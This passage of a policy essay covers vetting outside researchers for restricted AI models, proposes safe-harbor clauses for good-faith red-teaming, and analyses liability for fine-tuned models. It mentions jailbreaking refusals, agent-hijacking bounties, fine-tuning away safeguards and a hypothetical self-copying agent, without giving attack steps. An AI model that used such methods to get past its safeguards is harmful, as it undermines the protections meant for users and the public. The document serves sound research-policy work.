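One advantage of a public body over the developer is that the researcher's findings can't embarrass it in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act gives national regulators a similar job, deciding which researchers may study the internal data of the largest online platforms. But the law requires those researchers to be affiliated with a research organisation, so copying it would exclude people without an institution. The events of June 2026 are another reason for caution, because a government that vouches for researchers can also exclude them for political reasons. A public body is most useful for hearing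 appeals and reviewing access to the few most dangerous models.

How a developer combines the methods matters as much as which ones it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that checks based on track record, sponsor and public body each reject 40% of honest applicants and admit 5% of attackers, and that their errors are independent. If applicants must pass all three, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of honest people get in. If passing any one is enough, about 94% of honest people get in, but so do about 14% of attackers.

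If the developer also required an identity check that turned away 5% of honest people and half of the attackers, about 89% of honest applicants and 7% of attackers would pass. From 1,000 honest applicants and ten attackers, the developer would admit about 889 honest people and probably one attacker or none.

In practice the errors are correlated. Someone without a track record is also less likely to have a sponsor, so the scheme would exclude more honest people than calculated. An attacker who can fake one kind of evidence may also be able to fake another. Still, the calculation supports requiring an identity check plus one other proof of the applicant's choice. The developer can then limit the harm from an occasional wrong approval by logging sessions and letting access expire.

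### The tester in Case C

The tester could get into Blue or Defense Access with an identity check alone, if she has accepted documents and a paid plan. That would give her Anthropic's strongest hacking models, but not OpenAI's specialised ones. Neither company's access would permit her to attack the safeguards, so she needs a separate agreement with the developer for that.

Her track record may be enough for that agreement. She is self-taught, but if she has reported flaws to software companies, the developer can check those reports in public lists. If she has only practiced privately, she has no record to show. She could then ask a non-profit to sponsor her, using the review panel's approval of her plan as a starting point. A public body would probably take too long for a project of a few weeks, but it could hear her appeal if the developer refused.

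The developer also doesn't need to loosen the model's safeguards for her, as Daybreak and its rival do, because she wants to test the safeguards that an attacker would face. She needs only the ordinary version of the restricted model and written permission to try to get past its refusals. If the safeguards hold, she learns nothing that would help an attack, and if they fail, the developer has a log of exactly how they failed.

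An attacker posing as a tester could still use any harmful output that gets past the safeguards. The agreement should therefore name the practice systems the tester may attack, cap her hours, end automatically after two or three months, and require her to stop and report as soon as she finds a serious failure. Under these terms, a developer could reasonably admit a tester who has no employer or work e-mail address.

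### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

A developer should be free to refuse people, because some applicants will be dangerous and no check can identify them all. But a refusal that nobody explains or reviews can hide a simple error, or a wish to keep critics away. A legislature could require the following from any large developer that restricts a model to approved users:

1. Publish the criteria and the evidence that counts. At least one route must be open to people without an institution, including those who want to test the developer's own safeguards.
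2. Decide on defensive access within five working days and on deeper access within 20. If the developer misses the deadline, a senior employee must take over the case. The delay shouldn't count as approval.
3. Tell a rejected applicant which criterion they failed and what evidence could change the result. The developer may withhold details that would help someone cheat the check.
4. Let the applicant appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision, and answer within ten working days.
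5. Send the appeal outside the company if the project concerns the developer's own safeguards. A public body or an independent panel could hear it.
6. Suspend access immediately if there are signs of danger, but give a reason within two working days and review the decision within five. If the developer made the mistake, it should restore the access without a new application.
7. Publish the number of applications, refusals, appeals and reversals each year, with separate figures for individuals.

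Anthropic's two-day target suggests that the first deadline is realistic. The outside appeal would cost more, but few cases should need it. The reviewer should be able to order a new decision or recommend narrower access, but not force a developer to give someone it still distrusts access to a highly dangerous model. A developer that rejects the recommendation should have to publish its reasons, without naming the applicant.

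Governments should follow similar rules when they restrict access. An order like the one from June 2026 should name the danger, expire after a fixed period unless officials renew it, and let affected researchers apply for an exception. Officials may have to keep some evidence secret, but they can still say which users the order covers and when they will review it.

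## Drafting a safe harbor for good-faith research

A developer that has given an outside researcher access can still close the account or threaten to sue if it dislikes the results. Two promises would prevent this. A legal safe harbor protects good-faith researchers from legal action, and a technical safe harbor commits the developer not to suspend or slow down their accounts for good-faith testing. Researchers need both, because closing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit.

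### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to make both promises. They summarised the idea in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. The full argument is in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), whose 23 authors include Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney kept banning. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most details to protect the people involved.

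They also describe how the fear of a ban affects research. Some colleagues chose milder attacks than they wanted, or showed their results only to close contacts. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker added that less prominent researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. This evidence comes from informal conversations, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out people who were too worried to start this research, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

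Their legal commitment has four parts. The company promises not to bring claims under copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, and it treats the research as authorised under the hacking law. It waives any of its terms that forbid the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

Under the technical commitment, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and doesn't limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It also runs an access programme with independent review, hears appeals and restores accounts it wrongly penalised.

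In return, researchers test only the systems that the company's policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period. They must not disrupt the service. If a test exposes other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

In principle, this protection depends on what researchers do, not who they are, but the paper's appendix sketches a procedure for flagged accounts that departs from this. The company could suspend anyone who hadn't registered their research beforehand, and would ask whether those who had registered belonged to a recognised research institution. The nurse in Case A would fail both tests. A safe harbor should therefore adopt the paper's commitments without the appendix's procedure.

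### What developers promised then and promise now

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found no full safe harbor for research on how models behave. OpenAI came closest, extending its legal protection from security research to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of their paper, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere permitted stress tests if the tester reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor.

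Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. Since then, OpenAI has mainly added programmes that reward particular kinds of finding. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety flaws, such as planted text that reliably hijacks someone's AI agent. The bounty also covers ways to evade an account ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm if there is a definite way to fix it. In its general disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith, but it doesn't promise not to sue and refers readers to the bounty rules. If the nurse reported dangerous overdose advice, she couldn't tell from that policy whether she was protected.

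Testing for biological misuse comes with more conditions. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 round, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, so testers had permission to do the work but not to tell the public about it.

Research grants don't solve the problem either. The Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* describes programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that gave safety researchers around $1,000 of free use of the companies' models. The standard usage policies still applied, so a developer could fund research that its own terms forbade.

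In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers against third-party claims. The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

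The announcement named no organisation that had adopted the text. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's guide says customers must switch on the AI safe harbor separately from the older one for ordinary security research. Adopters display a badge on their programme page, so a regulator could check the main developers in an afternoon. On the public evidence here, no major developer has adopted both commitments for ordinary testing of model behaviour.

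The strongest existing promise is European. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its final text on testers is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers that sign must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' testing or publications, provided that the evaluators:

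- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data
- do not deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws.

A private person can qualify, because the chapter defines an independent evaluator as a "natural or legal person" free of the developer's control. However, the developer chooses the evaluators by its own published criteria, and the ban on retaliation protects only those evaluators, not the nurse with her ordinary subscription. The passage on retaliation also names nobody to whom an evaluator could complain. The developer need not provide this access if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment. The chapter's drafters assumed that only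 about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

### Whom each kind of promise binds

A safe harbor can only limit the people or bodies that it binds.

| Instrument | Does it bind the developer? | Does it bind prosecutors? | Does it stop an injured third party from suing? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's policy | Yes | No | No | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer signed | No | No | The developer, by leaving the Code |
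| US Justice Department policy | No | Federal prosecutors, but a defendant can't enforce it | No | A later administration |
| State law | Yes, within the state's powers | That state's prosecutors | Only if the law covers private claims | The state legislature |
| Federal law | Yes | Federal prosecutors, and state ones if the law covers them | Only if the law covers private claims | Congress |

A developer's promise can still help a researcher in a criminal case. Hacking charges usually depend on whether the owner authorised the access, so a published statement that good-faith research is authorised makes such charges much harder to prove. But the developer can't authorise an attack on somebody else's website or make illegal images legal.

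The Justice Department's policy covers only security flaws, which leaves a gap where AI researchers most need protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

A statute gives the strongest protection but takes the longest to pass and is the hardest to correct. It therefore makes sense for developers to publish a policy now and for a legislature to enact the parts that work. Legislators shouldn't wait for every developer to publish a policy, because the companies most likely to ban critics are also the least likely to adopt one.

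### Model clauses

A developer could publish the first eight clauses below as its policy. A legislature could enact them by changing "will" to "must" and adding the ninth.

**Who is covered.** The narrowest option is to protect only people the developer has selected, as the EU Code does. A second is to protect only people who belong to a recognised institution, which would exclude everyone in the three cases. The third is to protect anyone who behaves properly. Only this option serves independent researchers, and the later clauses can deal with the strangers it would also cover. The text should also protect reviewers and sponsors, who may otherwise refuse to help people they don't know.

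> **1.** This safe harbor protects anyone who does good-faith research on the developer's models, even if they have no employer, institution or prior permission. It also protects people who review or sponsor the research in good faith.

Traditional safe harbors protect research on security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Longpre and colleagues would extend this protection to research on any flaw in the system, including every kind of output that the usage policy forbids. The wider scope is better because the most harmful answers may involve no security failure.

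The safe harbor should exclude access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", wording taken from Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack. However, the developer's own terms decide what its users may do. If those terms forbid jailbreaks, the developer could argue that no jailbreak was ever authorised, and the safe harbor would not protect researchers who test for them. The clause therefore has to separate permission to use an account from rules about what users may type into it.

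> **2.** Research means testing how a model behaves or fails, including by trying to get outputs that the developer's terms forbid. It also includes altering a model whose weights the developer has published, but not releasing the altered model. The researcher must have permission to use every account and system involved. Breaking a rule about what users may ask, or how they may study the answers, does not cancel that permission.

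HackerOne defines good faith in nearly the same way as the Justice Department. The definition is sound, but who applies it matters more. A company that is the sole judge of good faith can withdraw its promise whenever a finding embarrasses it. HackerOne's guide doesn't allow the company to be the sole judge. It tells the two sides to seek agreement, then look to best practice if they can't agree. AI researchers have much less established practice to consult than security researchers, who have decades of it, so an AI safe harbor needs a person who can settle disputes.

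The guide also advises researchers to ask the developer about borderline tests before running them. That would help more if the developer's answer were binding.

> **3.** Research is in good faith if its main purpose is to find, understand or help fix a flaw and the researcher takes reasonable care to avoid harm. Payment, criticism of the developer and honest mistakes do not prove bad faith. If the researcher sent a plan to the developer, a funder or a review panel before the test and kept to it, the developer must presume good faith unless it has evidence to the contrary. The developer will answer questions about a planned test within five working days and will stand by its answer.

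A safe harbor should limit testing according to the question the researcher is asking. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy limits security testers to actions "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One successful break-in may be enough to prove a security hole, but often the important question about a chatbot is how frequently it fails. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers, a tester needs about 750 answers to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01²). About 15 of those answers would be dangerous, so a rule that stopped her after the first would make the measurement impossible.

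Reporting duties also need a limit on how long they can delay publication. If protection depends on following the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer could write one that never allows publication. The EU Code prevents this by capping the delay at 30 business days, with exceptions for unusually dangerous findings.

> **4.** The researcher will produce no more dangerous material than the research question requires and will keep it secure. They will not deliberately disrupt the service, and they will stop if a test exposes other people's data. They will report serious flaws through the developer's published procedure. That procedure may delay publication only for a fixed period.

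A narrow safe harbor promises only that the developer won't sue. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also promises in its bug bounty rules not to notify the police about accidental or good-faith violations, and not to pass on a researcher's name without written permission. Both additions matter to people without an employer's lawyer, for whom even a brief police investigation may be ruinous.

> **5.** The developer will not sue a researcher or report them to the police over protected research, unless the law requires a report. It authorises the research for the purposes of hacking and copyright law, and waives any term or licence condition that forbids it. If someone else takes legal action, the developer will confirm this in writing. It will not disclose the researcher's identity without their written permission unless the law requires it.

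**The technical promise** is the harder clause to write, because an automated system may ban an account long before any employee knows that the user is a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest two remedies. Trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and give them access through a traceable key, but those organisations would be responsible for any misuse and might accept only people they know. Or the developer could review suspensions afterwards. An independent researcher needs the second remedy in any case, and sending a plan under clause 3 would make the review faster.

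The clause should also name forms of retaliation that are less obvious than a ban. A developer could leave an account open but slow it down, reject the researcher's next application or refuse to open another account with the same credit card. The EU Code forbids technical retaliation without defining it, so a developer could dispute whether any of these count.

A safe harbor doesn't give the researcher a right to answers from the model. The model can still refuse requests, and the researcher often wants to study those refusals.

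> **6.** The developer will not suspend, slow down or restrict an account, or refuse later access, because of protected research or its publication. It may pause a test at once if it reasonably believes that continuing could cause serious harm. It will explain the pause within two working days, and someone who did not order the pause will review it within five.

HackerOne's safe harbor excludes extortion, as did OpenAI's bounty rules when SiliconANGLE (2023) described them. The EU Code excludes activities that pose a significant risk to the public. This is reasonable in principle, but a cautious lawyer could apply it to almost any test of dangerous capabilities. A short list of forbidden acts is easier to follow. It is fair to require a separate agreement for research on the most dangerous subjects, since even one successful answer from a model could do harm if it leaked.

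> **7.** This safe harbor does not cover threats or extortion, tests on other people's systems without their consent, borrowed accounts, new accounts opened to evade a ban, or sexual images of children. A researcher needs a written agreement with the developer before trying to obtain working instructions for weapons of mass destruction. A researcher who does something excluded keeps protection for their other work.

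When a researcher disputes a company's decision, an internal appeal is inexpensive, but it leaves the company reviewing its own decision. Few people on a small grant can afford to take the dispute to an independent court. An outside reviewer is a workable compromise, and a researcher who loses could still go to court where the law allows it.

Retaliation is hard to prove because only the developer knows why it closed a researcher's account. The draft therefore requires the developer to explain any restriction it imposes soon after a critical finding. It also adopts HackerOne's rule that an organisation can't remove protection retroactively.

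> **8.** If the developer and the researcher disagree about whether this safe harbor applies, a reviewer independent of both will decide within ten working days. The developer must show that the researcher broke a condition. If the developer restricted the account within 90 days of learning of the researcher's findings, it must also show that it would have done so regardless of the findings. If the developer fails to show what this clause requires, it will restore the account and refund any fees for the time the account was restricted. Later changes to this policy do not affect research already done.

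**Extra wording for a statute.** Only a legislature can change the criminal law. It should also remove an excuse developers could give for blocking researchers. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io proposes a sentence stating that an AI safety law doesn't require developers to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is allowed to test. The laws don't require such restrictions now, but the sentence would give a developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the company allows requests for this research. The ninth clause extends the idea to research on the model itself.

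> **9.** Research that meets these conditions is not an offence under this state's computer crime law and gives the developer no right to sue. This Act does not require a developer to block or monitor such research, or security testing approved by a system's owner.

### Objections to a safe harbor

The first worry is that malicious users will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards, so a criminal gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because an attacker may need a model for only an afternoon. A rule requiring the developer to contact users before acting would give the attacker that time. Clause 6 therefore lets the developer pause a dangerous test immediately and settle any dispute later.

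False claims would also take staff time. Suppose a developer bans 5,000 accounts a month for misuse and a tenth of the owners say they were doing research. An assistant spends ten minutes on each of the 500 claims, looking for a plan, notes or a flaw report that predates the ban. If 50 claims pass this check and a reviewer spends two hours on each, the total is about 183 hours a month, less than two full-time employees would work. The real number of claims could be much higher, especially if banned users share a template, but a large developer could pay for several times this amount of work.

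A researcher may object that the safe harbor offers little reassurance before a test if a reviewer decides only afterwards whether they took "reasonable care". The presumption in clause 3 and the developer's binding answers reduce this uncertainty, and published decisions would reduce it further. Some would remain, particularly for new kinds of test, which cautious researchers might still avoid. A safe harbor can't fully solve that without also protecting reckless researchers.

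Developers also fear losing the power to stop abuse. Under this draft they keep their filters, their usage limits and the power to pause a test, but they can no longer ban or restrict someone because of protected research. This is a drawback when the evidence is ambiguous, since a developer may have to restore an account it still distrusts. But it can watch that account closely and act again if the user breaks a condition.

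The evidence doesn't yet show how large these drawbacks would be, and Longpre and colleagues call for more empirical work on the trade-offs. A developer could run the policy for six months and publish how many people claimed protection, how many claims its reviewers rejected and how many restored accounts later misused the model. If misuse were common, a legislature could narrow clause 6 and keep the legal promise.

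### What the draft does for the three cases

The nurse in **Case A** gains the most. Clause 2 covers her repeated attempts to get past the chatbot's refusals, even though they break the developer's terms and may involve no security flaw. She can collect several hundred answers to measure how often the model gives dangerous advice. She should first send the developer a short plan, which would take a few minutes. If an automated system bans her anyway, she can appeal with that plan and her notes, but she must not open another account while she waits.

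In **Case C**, the safe harbor doesn't guarantee the tester access to the restricted model. The developer can still reject her application, and her only recourse is then to appeal. Once she is admitted, the developer can't hold the usage policy against her for attacking the safeguards. The draft would protect her if she made an honest mistake, such as misreading the limits of her access agreement, but not if she used a friend's login. Before signing, she should check that the agreement doesn't permanently ban publishing, since a contract she signs voluntarily may override the developer's general policy. A statute could make such a ban unenforceable.

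The programmer in **Case B** gains much less, as does anyone who only downloads open weights. He has no account with the model's developer, so the technical promise would help only if he used a closed model to write his training examples. The legal promise matters only if the model's licence restricts him. For an experiment on his own computer, clause 5 would waive Meta's rule against deliberately removing Llama 4's safety measures.

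Clause 2 doesn't cover publishing his altered model, because the people whom a released model might harm have no say in what the developer promises him. Even a developer that wanted to protect the release couldn't stop a hosting site from deleting the file or an injured user from suing him.

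## Assigning liability for a fine-tuned model

If someone sues the programmer in Case B over an injury, the court will need to know whether he fine-tuned the model in private, published his method or training data, or released the altered weights, because these acts carry very different risks.

American courts would probably decide such a case under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to govern the most advanced AI until legislatures pass stronger rules, and argues that negligence should be its main tool. Courts have begun to hear suits over such models, including several against the chatbot companies OpenAI and Character Technologies. No court appears to have ruled on harm from a model that an outsider modified and released. Tort law varies considerably between states, as the Technology and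 Security Policy Center's *Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* points out, so someone who publishes a model nationwide can't count on the most lenient state's rules.

### Negligence and the three acts

To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and caused actual harm. Foreseeability matters for duty, breach and causation, because people usually have to guard only against harm they could have expected. Abungu (2026) proposes that courts decide duty using clear general categories that favour victims, and examine the particular facts only when they reach breach and causation. That would spare victims an expensive early argument, but it would also make it harder for a careful researcher to get a weak case dismissed before trial.

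Private fine-tuning rarely leads to a claim, because a model that stays on one computer hardly ever hurts anyone. The hobbyist in Case E could face one if his self-copying agent reached a stranger's computer and destroyed files there. He would have caused the damage directly, and leaving his machine connected to the internet would be strong evidence of carelessness. The biology graduate in Case D could face a claim if a thief took her laptop and misused the virology model on it. A court would ask whether she could have expected the theft and whether she had encrypted the disk.

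Publishing a method or a dataset gives people information, but somebody else still has to train the model. American courts seldom hold publishers responsible for what readers do. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a publisher by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting its guide. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A paper on how narrow training changes a model is much closer to the mushroom guide, while a dataset advertised as a way to make a model help with bombs is closer to the manual.

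The programmer takes the greatest legal risk when he releases the weights, because a stranger can then use the model just by running the file. Giving the model away doesn't protect him. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* argues that the supposed immunity of open-source developers draws on a discredited theory that once shielded charities from lawsuits.

Whether the programmer was careless depends partly on what precautions would have cost. Under one disputed formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions, conduct is negligent if P × L > B. P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B, in the version judges usually apply, is the cost of the precaution that the defendant skipped. Suppose a safety test before release costs the programmer $300 in time and computing, and lowers the chance of a $5 million injury from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. The test prevents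 an expected loss of $900 (5,000,000 × (1/5,000 − 1/50,000)), so skipping it is negligent under the formula. In a real case nobody would know these probabilities, and a jury would have to estimate them.

According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, so a voluntary standard can influence a verdict. A code of conduct that calls for an outside check before release could help a programmer who followed it and count against one who didn't. Such a code should set requirements that a person working alone can meet.

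### When someone else commits the crime

Causation is fairly easy to establish if a user installs the programmer's model without knowing what it is, follows its bad medical advice and falls ill. It is much harder to establish if a criminal deliberately chooses the model.

The victim must first show that the crime would not have happened without the model. If a thousand similar models were available, the criminal would probably have used another one, and the claim may fail. A model's marginal risk therefore affects liability as well as policy. The victim also has to find out which model the criminal used, which may be impossible.

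If the victim does identify the model, anyone who has kept the original can test whether a harmful output came from it or from the later changes, as Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. With open-weight models, both sides in a lawsuit can usually do this. They would put the same request to each version many times, since answers vary. If the original refuses and the altered model complies, that is evidence that the programmer's changes caused the harmful output. If both comply, his changes probably made no difference.

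The court must then decide whether the criminal's choice breaks the legal link between the release and the harm. Most American courts hold people liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if it was reasonably foreseeable, but some require it to have been especially foreseeable. A programmer who releases a capable model without safeguards can expect someone to misuse it. He has a better defence if the model only gives bad investment advice and a criminal finds an unrelated use for it.

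The original developer might also blame the programmer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a developer's defence that a user who jailbreaks its model breaks the chain of causation. It supports this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers with weak safeguards can't use it to escape liability. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. A developer whose safeguards disappear after an hour of ordinary training should have expected that, and a court could reasonably hold both the developer and the programmer responsible.

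### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, among other things, to document how the model works and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that neglects these duties risks a fine, which is separate from any compensation for victims. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that a modifier becomes one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

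The European Commission also gives a formula for estimating the computing power used to train many large language models: 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Suppose the programmer in Case B starts with a model of 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens:

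- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- **His fine-tuning:** 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

His training run is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. To reach it, he would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, his run takes about three chip-hours and costs less than $10. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.5 million chip-hours and cost more than $4 million.

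A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model counts as having systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. Oddly, for the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback is about 60 times lower than the threshold for someone who knows how much computing went into it. The programmer's run is still about 8,000 times too small to reach the fallback.

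Someone who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The FAQ also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

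### Where computing power misleads

The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. The modifier can calculate the figure before starting, without hiring an expert.

But the computing power used to modify a model is only a rough guide to whether it gained new abilities, and a very poor guide to whether it lost safeguards. A small training run can change a model a great deal, as the emergent misalignment experiments showed, and editing the weights directly takes no training at all. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that modifiers can raise the risk by improving a model's abilities or weakening its safeguards, and can do either by accident.

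A tiny fine-tuning run that strips the safeguards from a highly capable model might meet the Commission's underlying standard, a significant change in systemic risk, but fall far below the numerical threshold. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and could revise it, but a researcher reading the FAQ would reasonably conclude that small runs are exempt.

Hacker and Holweg would combine a threshold for computing power with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. This is the better approach, but the assessment needs a fixed method so that individuals can predict the result. The standard safety test proposed for project screening would work for most releases. The computing power used could still determine who has to write documentation, because documentation matters most when someone has rebuilt much of a model.

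European law already regulates some AI systems by what they produce. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports a new ban on AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them from generating such material. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, regardless of how much computing they had used.

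### American thresholds and SB 1047

American proposals set thresholds for both computing power and revenue, mainly so that they apply only to large companies. The June 2026 U.S. House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by its own developer. To count as a frontier developer, a company must also have annual revenue above $50 million. Although revenue is a sensible way to judge who can afford an audit, it is a poor predictor of who can cause harm, because someone with no income can release a dangerous file.

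The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) addressed modified models directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so it is now only a precedent for drafters. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

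The bill called a less extensively modified copy a "covered model derivative". Its wording on cheap fine-tuning was clumsy, but the evident aim was to keep the original developer responsible for small changes. That developer had to test for the risks of later modifications and take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue over violations.

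The programmer's fine-tuning run would have been about seven million times too small to make him a developer under SB 1047. There is a good argument for holding the original developer responsible instead, because a large developer can pay for testing and make safeguards harder to remove. But it can't supervise strangers who download its weights, so it might decide not to publish them. Williams and colleagues expect some duties on original developers to be necessary but warn that these could make developers too restrictive.

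SB 1047 contained an exclusion worth copying, for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A court could apply it when someone sues a researcher over a model that added nothing to what was already public.

### Compensation without fault in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people injured by defective products, including software, claim compensation without proving carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

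Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and increases the danger or creates a new one. Because the test is based on effects, a short training run could meet it. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification didn't affect. A third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim.

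The programmer would probably avoid all this by giving the weights away. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and according to its preamble, uploading such software to an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. If a company builds his model into a product it sells, the victim can claim from the company instead. Publishing a method carries even less risk, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. National negligence law still applies to everything the directive leaves out, so a careless release could lead to a claim.

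### Five ways to assign the loss

A legislature has at least five options, and it can combine some of them. The table shows who ends up paying for an injury under each.

| Option | If the researcher was careful | If the researcher was careless | If the researcher can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Victim | Researcher, if the victim can prove negligence | Victim, unless another careless party can pay |
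| Liability only for releasing weights | Victim | Researcher for a release; victim for harm from private work or a published method | Victim, unless another careless party can pay |
| Strict liability for dangerous capabilities | Researcher | Researcher | Victim |
| Research defence tied to precautions | Victim | Researcher | Victim, unless another careless party can pay |
| Insurance through a host organisation | Victim, unless strict liability also applies | Insurer, up to the policy's limit | Insurer up to the limit, then the victim |

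The easiest choice is to have no special rule and let courts adapt negligence law to new facts, but a researcher might wait years for the first clear decision. Limiting liability to releasing weights would assure researchers that they aren't liable for private experiments or published papers. The rule would need an exception for someone like the hobbyist in Case E, whose experiment could damage other people's computers without a release.

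Strict liability means paying for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Some scholars favour it for catastrophic harm, partly because victims could hardly prove what went wrong inside a model. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes better account of an activity's benefits to other people. This matters for independent researchers, who earn little or nothing from a finding that may protect millions of users. Strict liability should therefore apply only to releases that project screening would prohibit, such as a model trained to help people make weapons of mass destruction.

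Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. It could discourage individuals too. If the programmer tests his altered model and records that its safeguards are weaker, a future plaintiff could use that record against him, so a lawyer might advise him not to test. A research defence would reverse that incentive by protecting him only if he had run the test.

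To use the defence, a researcher would have to show that before the release they:

1. ran the standard safety test and published the results
2. had someone outside the project check the model
3. described the changes and weakened safeguards accurately on the download page
4. obtained approval if the project needed a review
5. had no specific reason to expect the misuse that occurred.

The defence should cover deliberate misuse by other people, but not harm to a user deceived by a misleading description. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* would go further and exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems, even though this may increase misuse. That would help the programmer, but it would protect a reckless person equally. Zhang's *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* makes the opposite case, that fine-tuning reshapes a model's behaviour and the law is wrong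 to treat it as ordinary use. A conditional defence gives Zhang's point some weight, because the person who chose the changes stays responsible until they have taken precautions.

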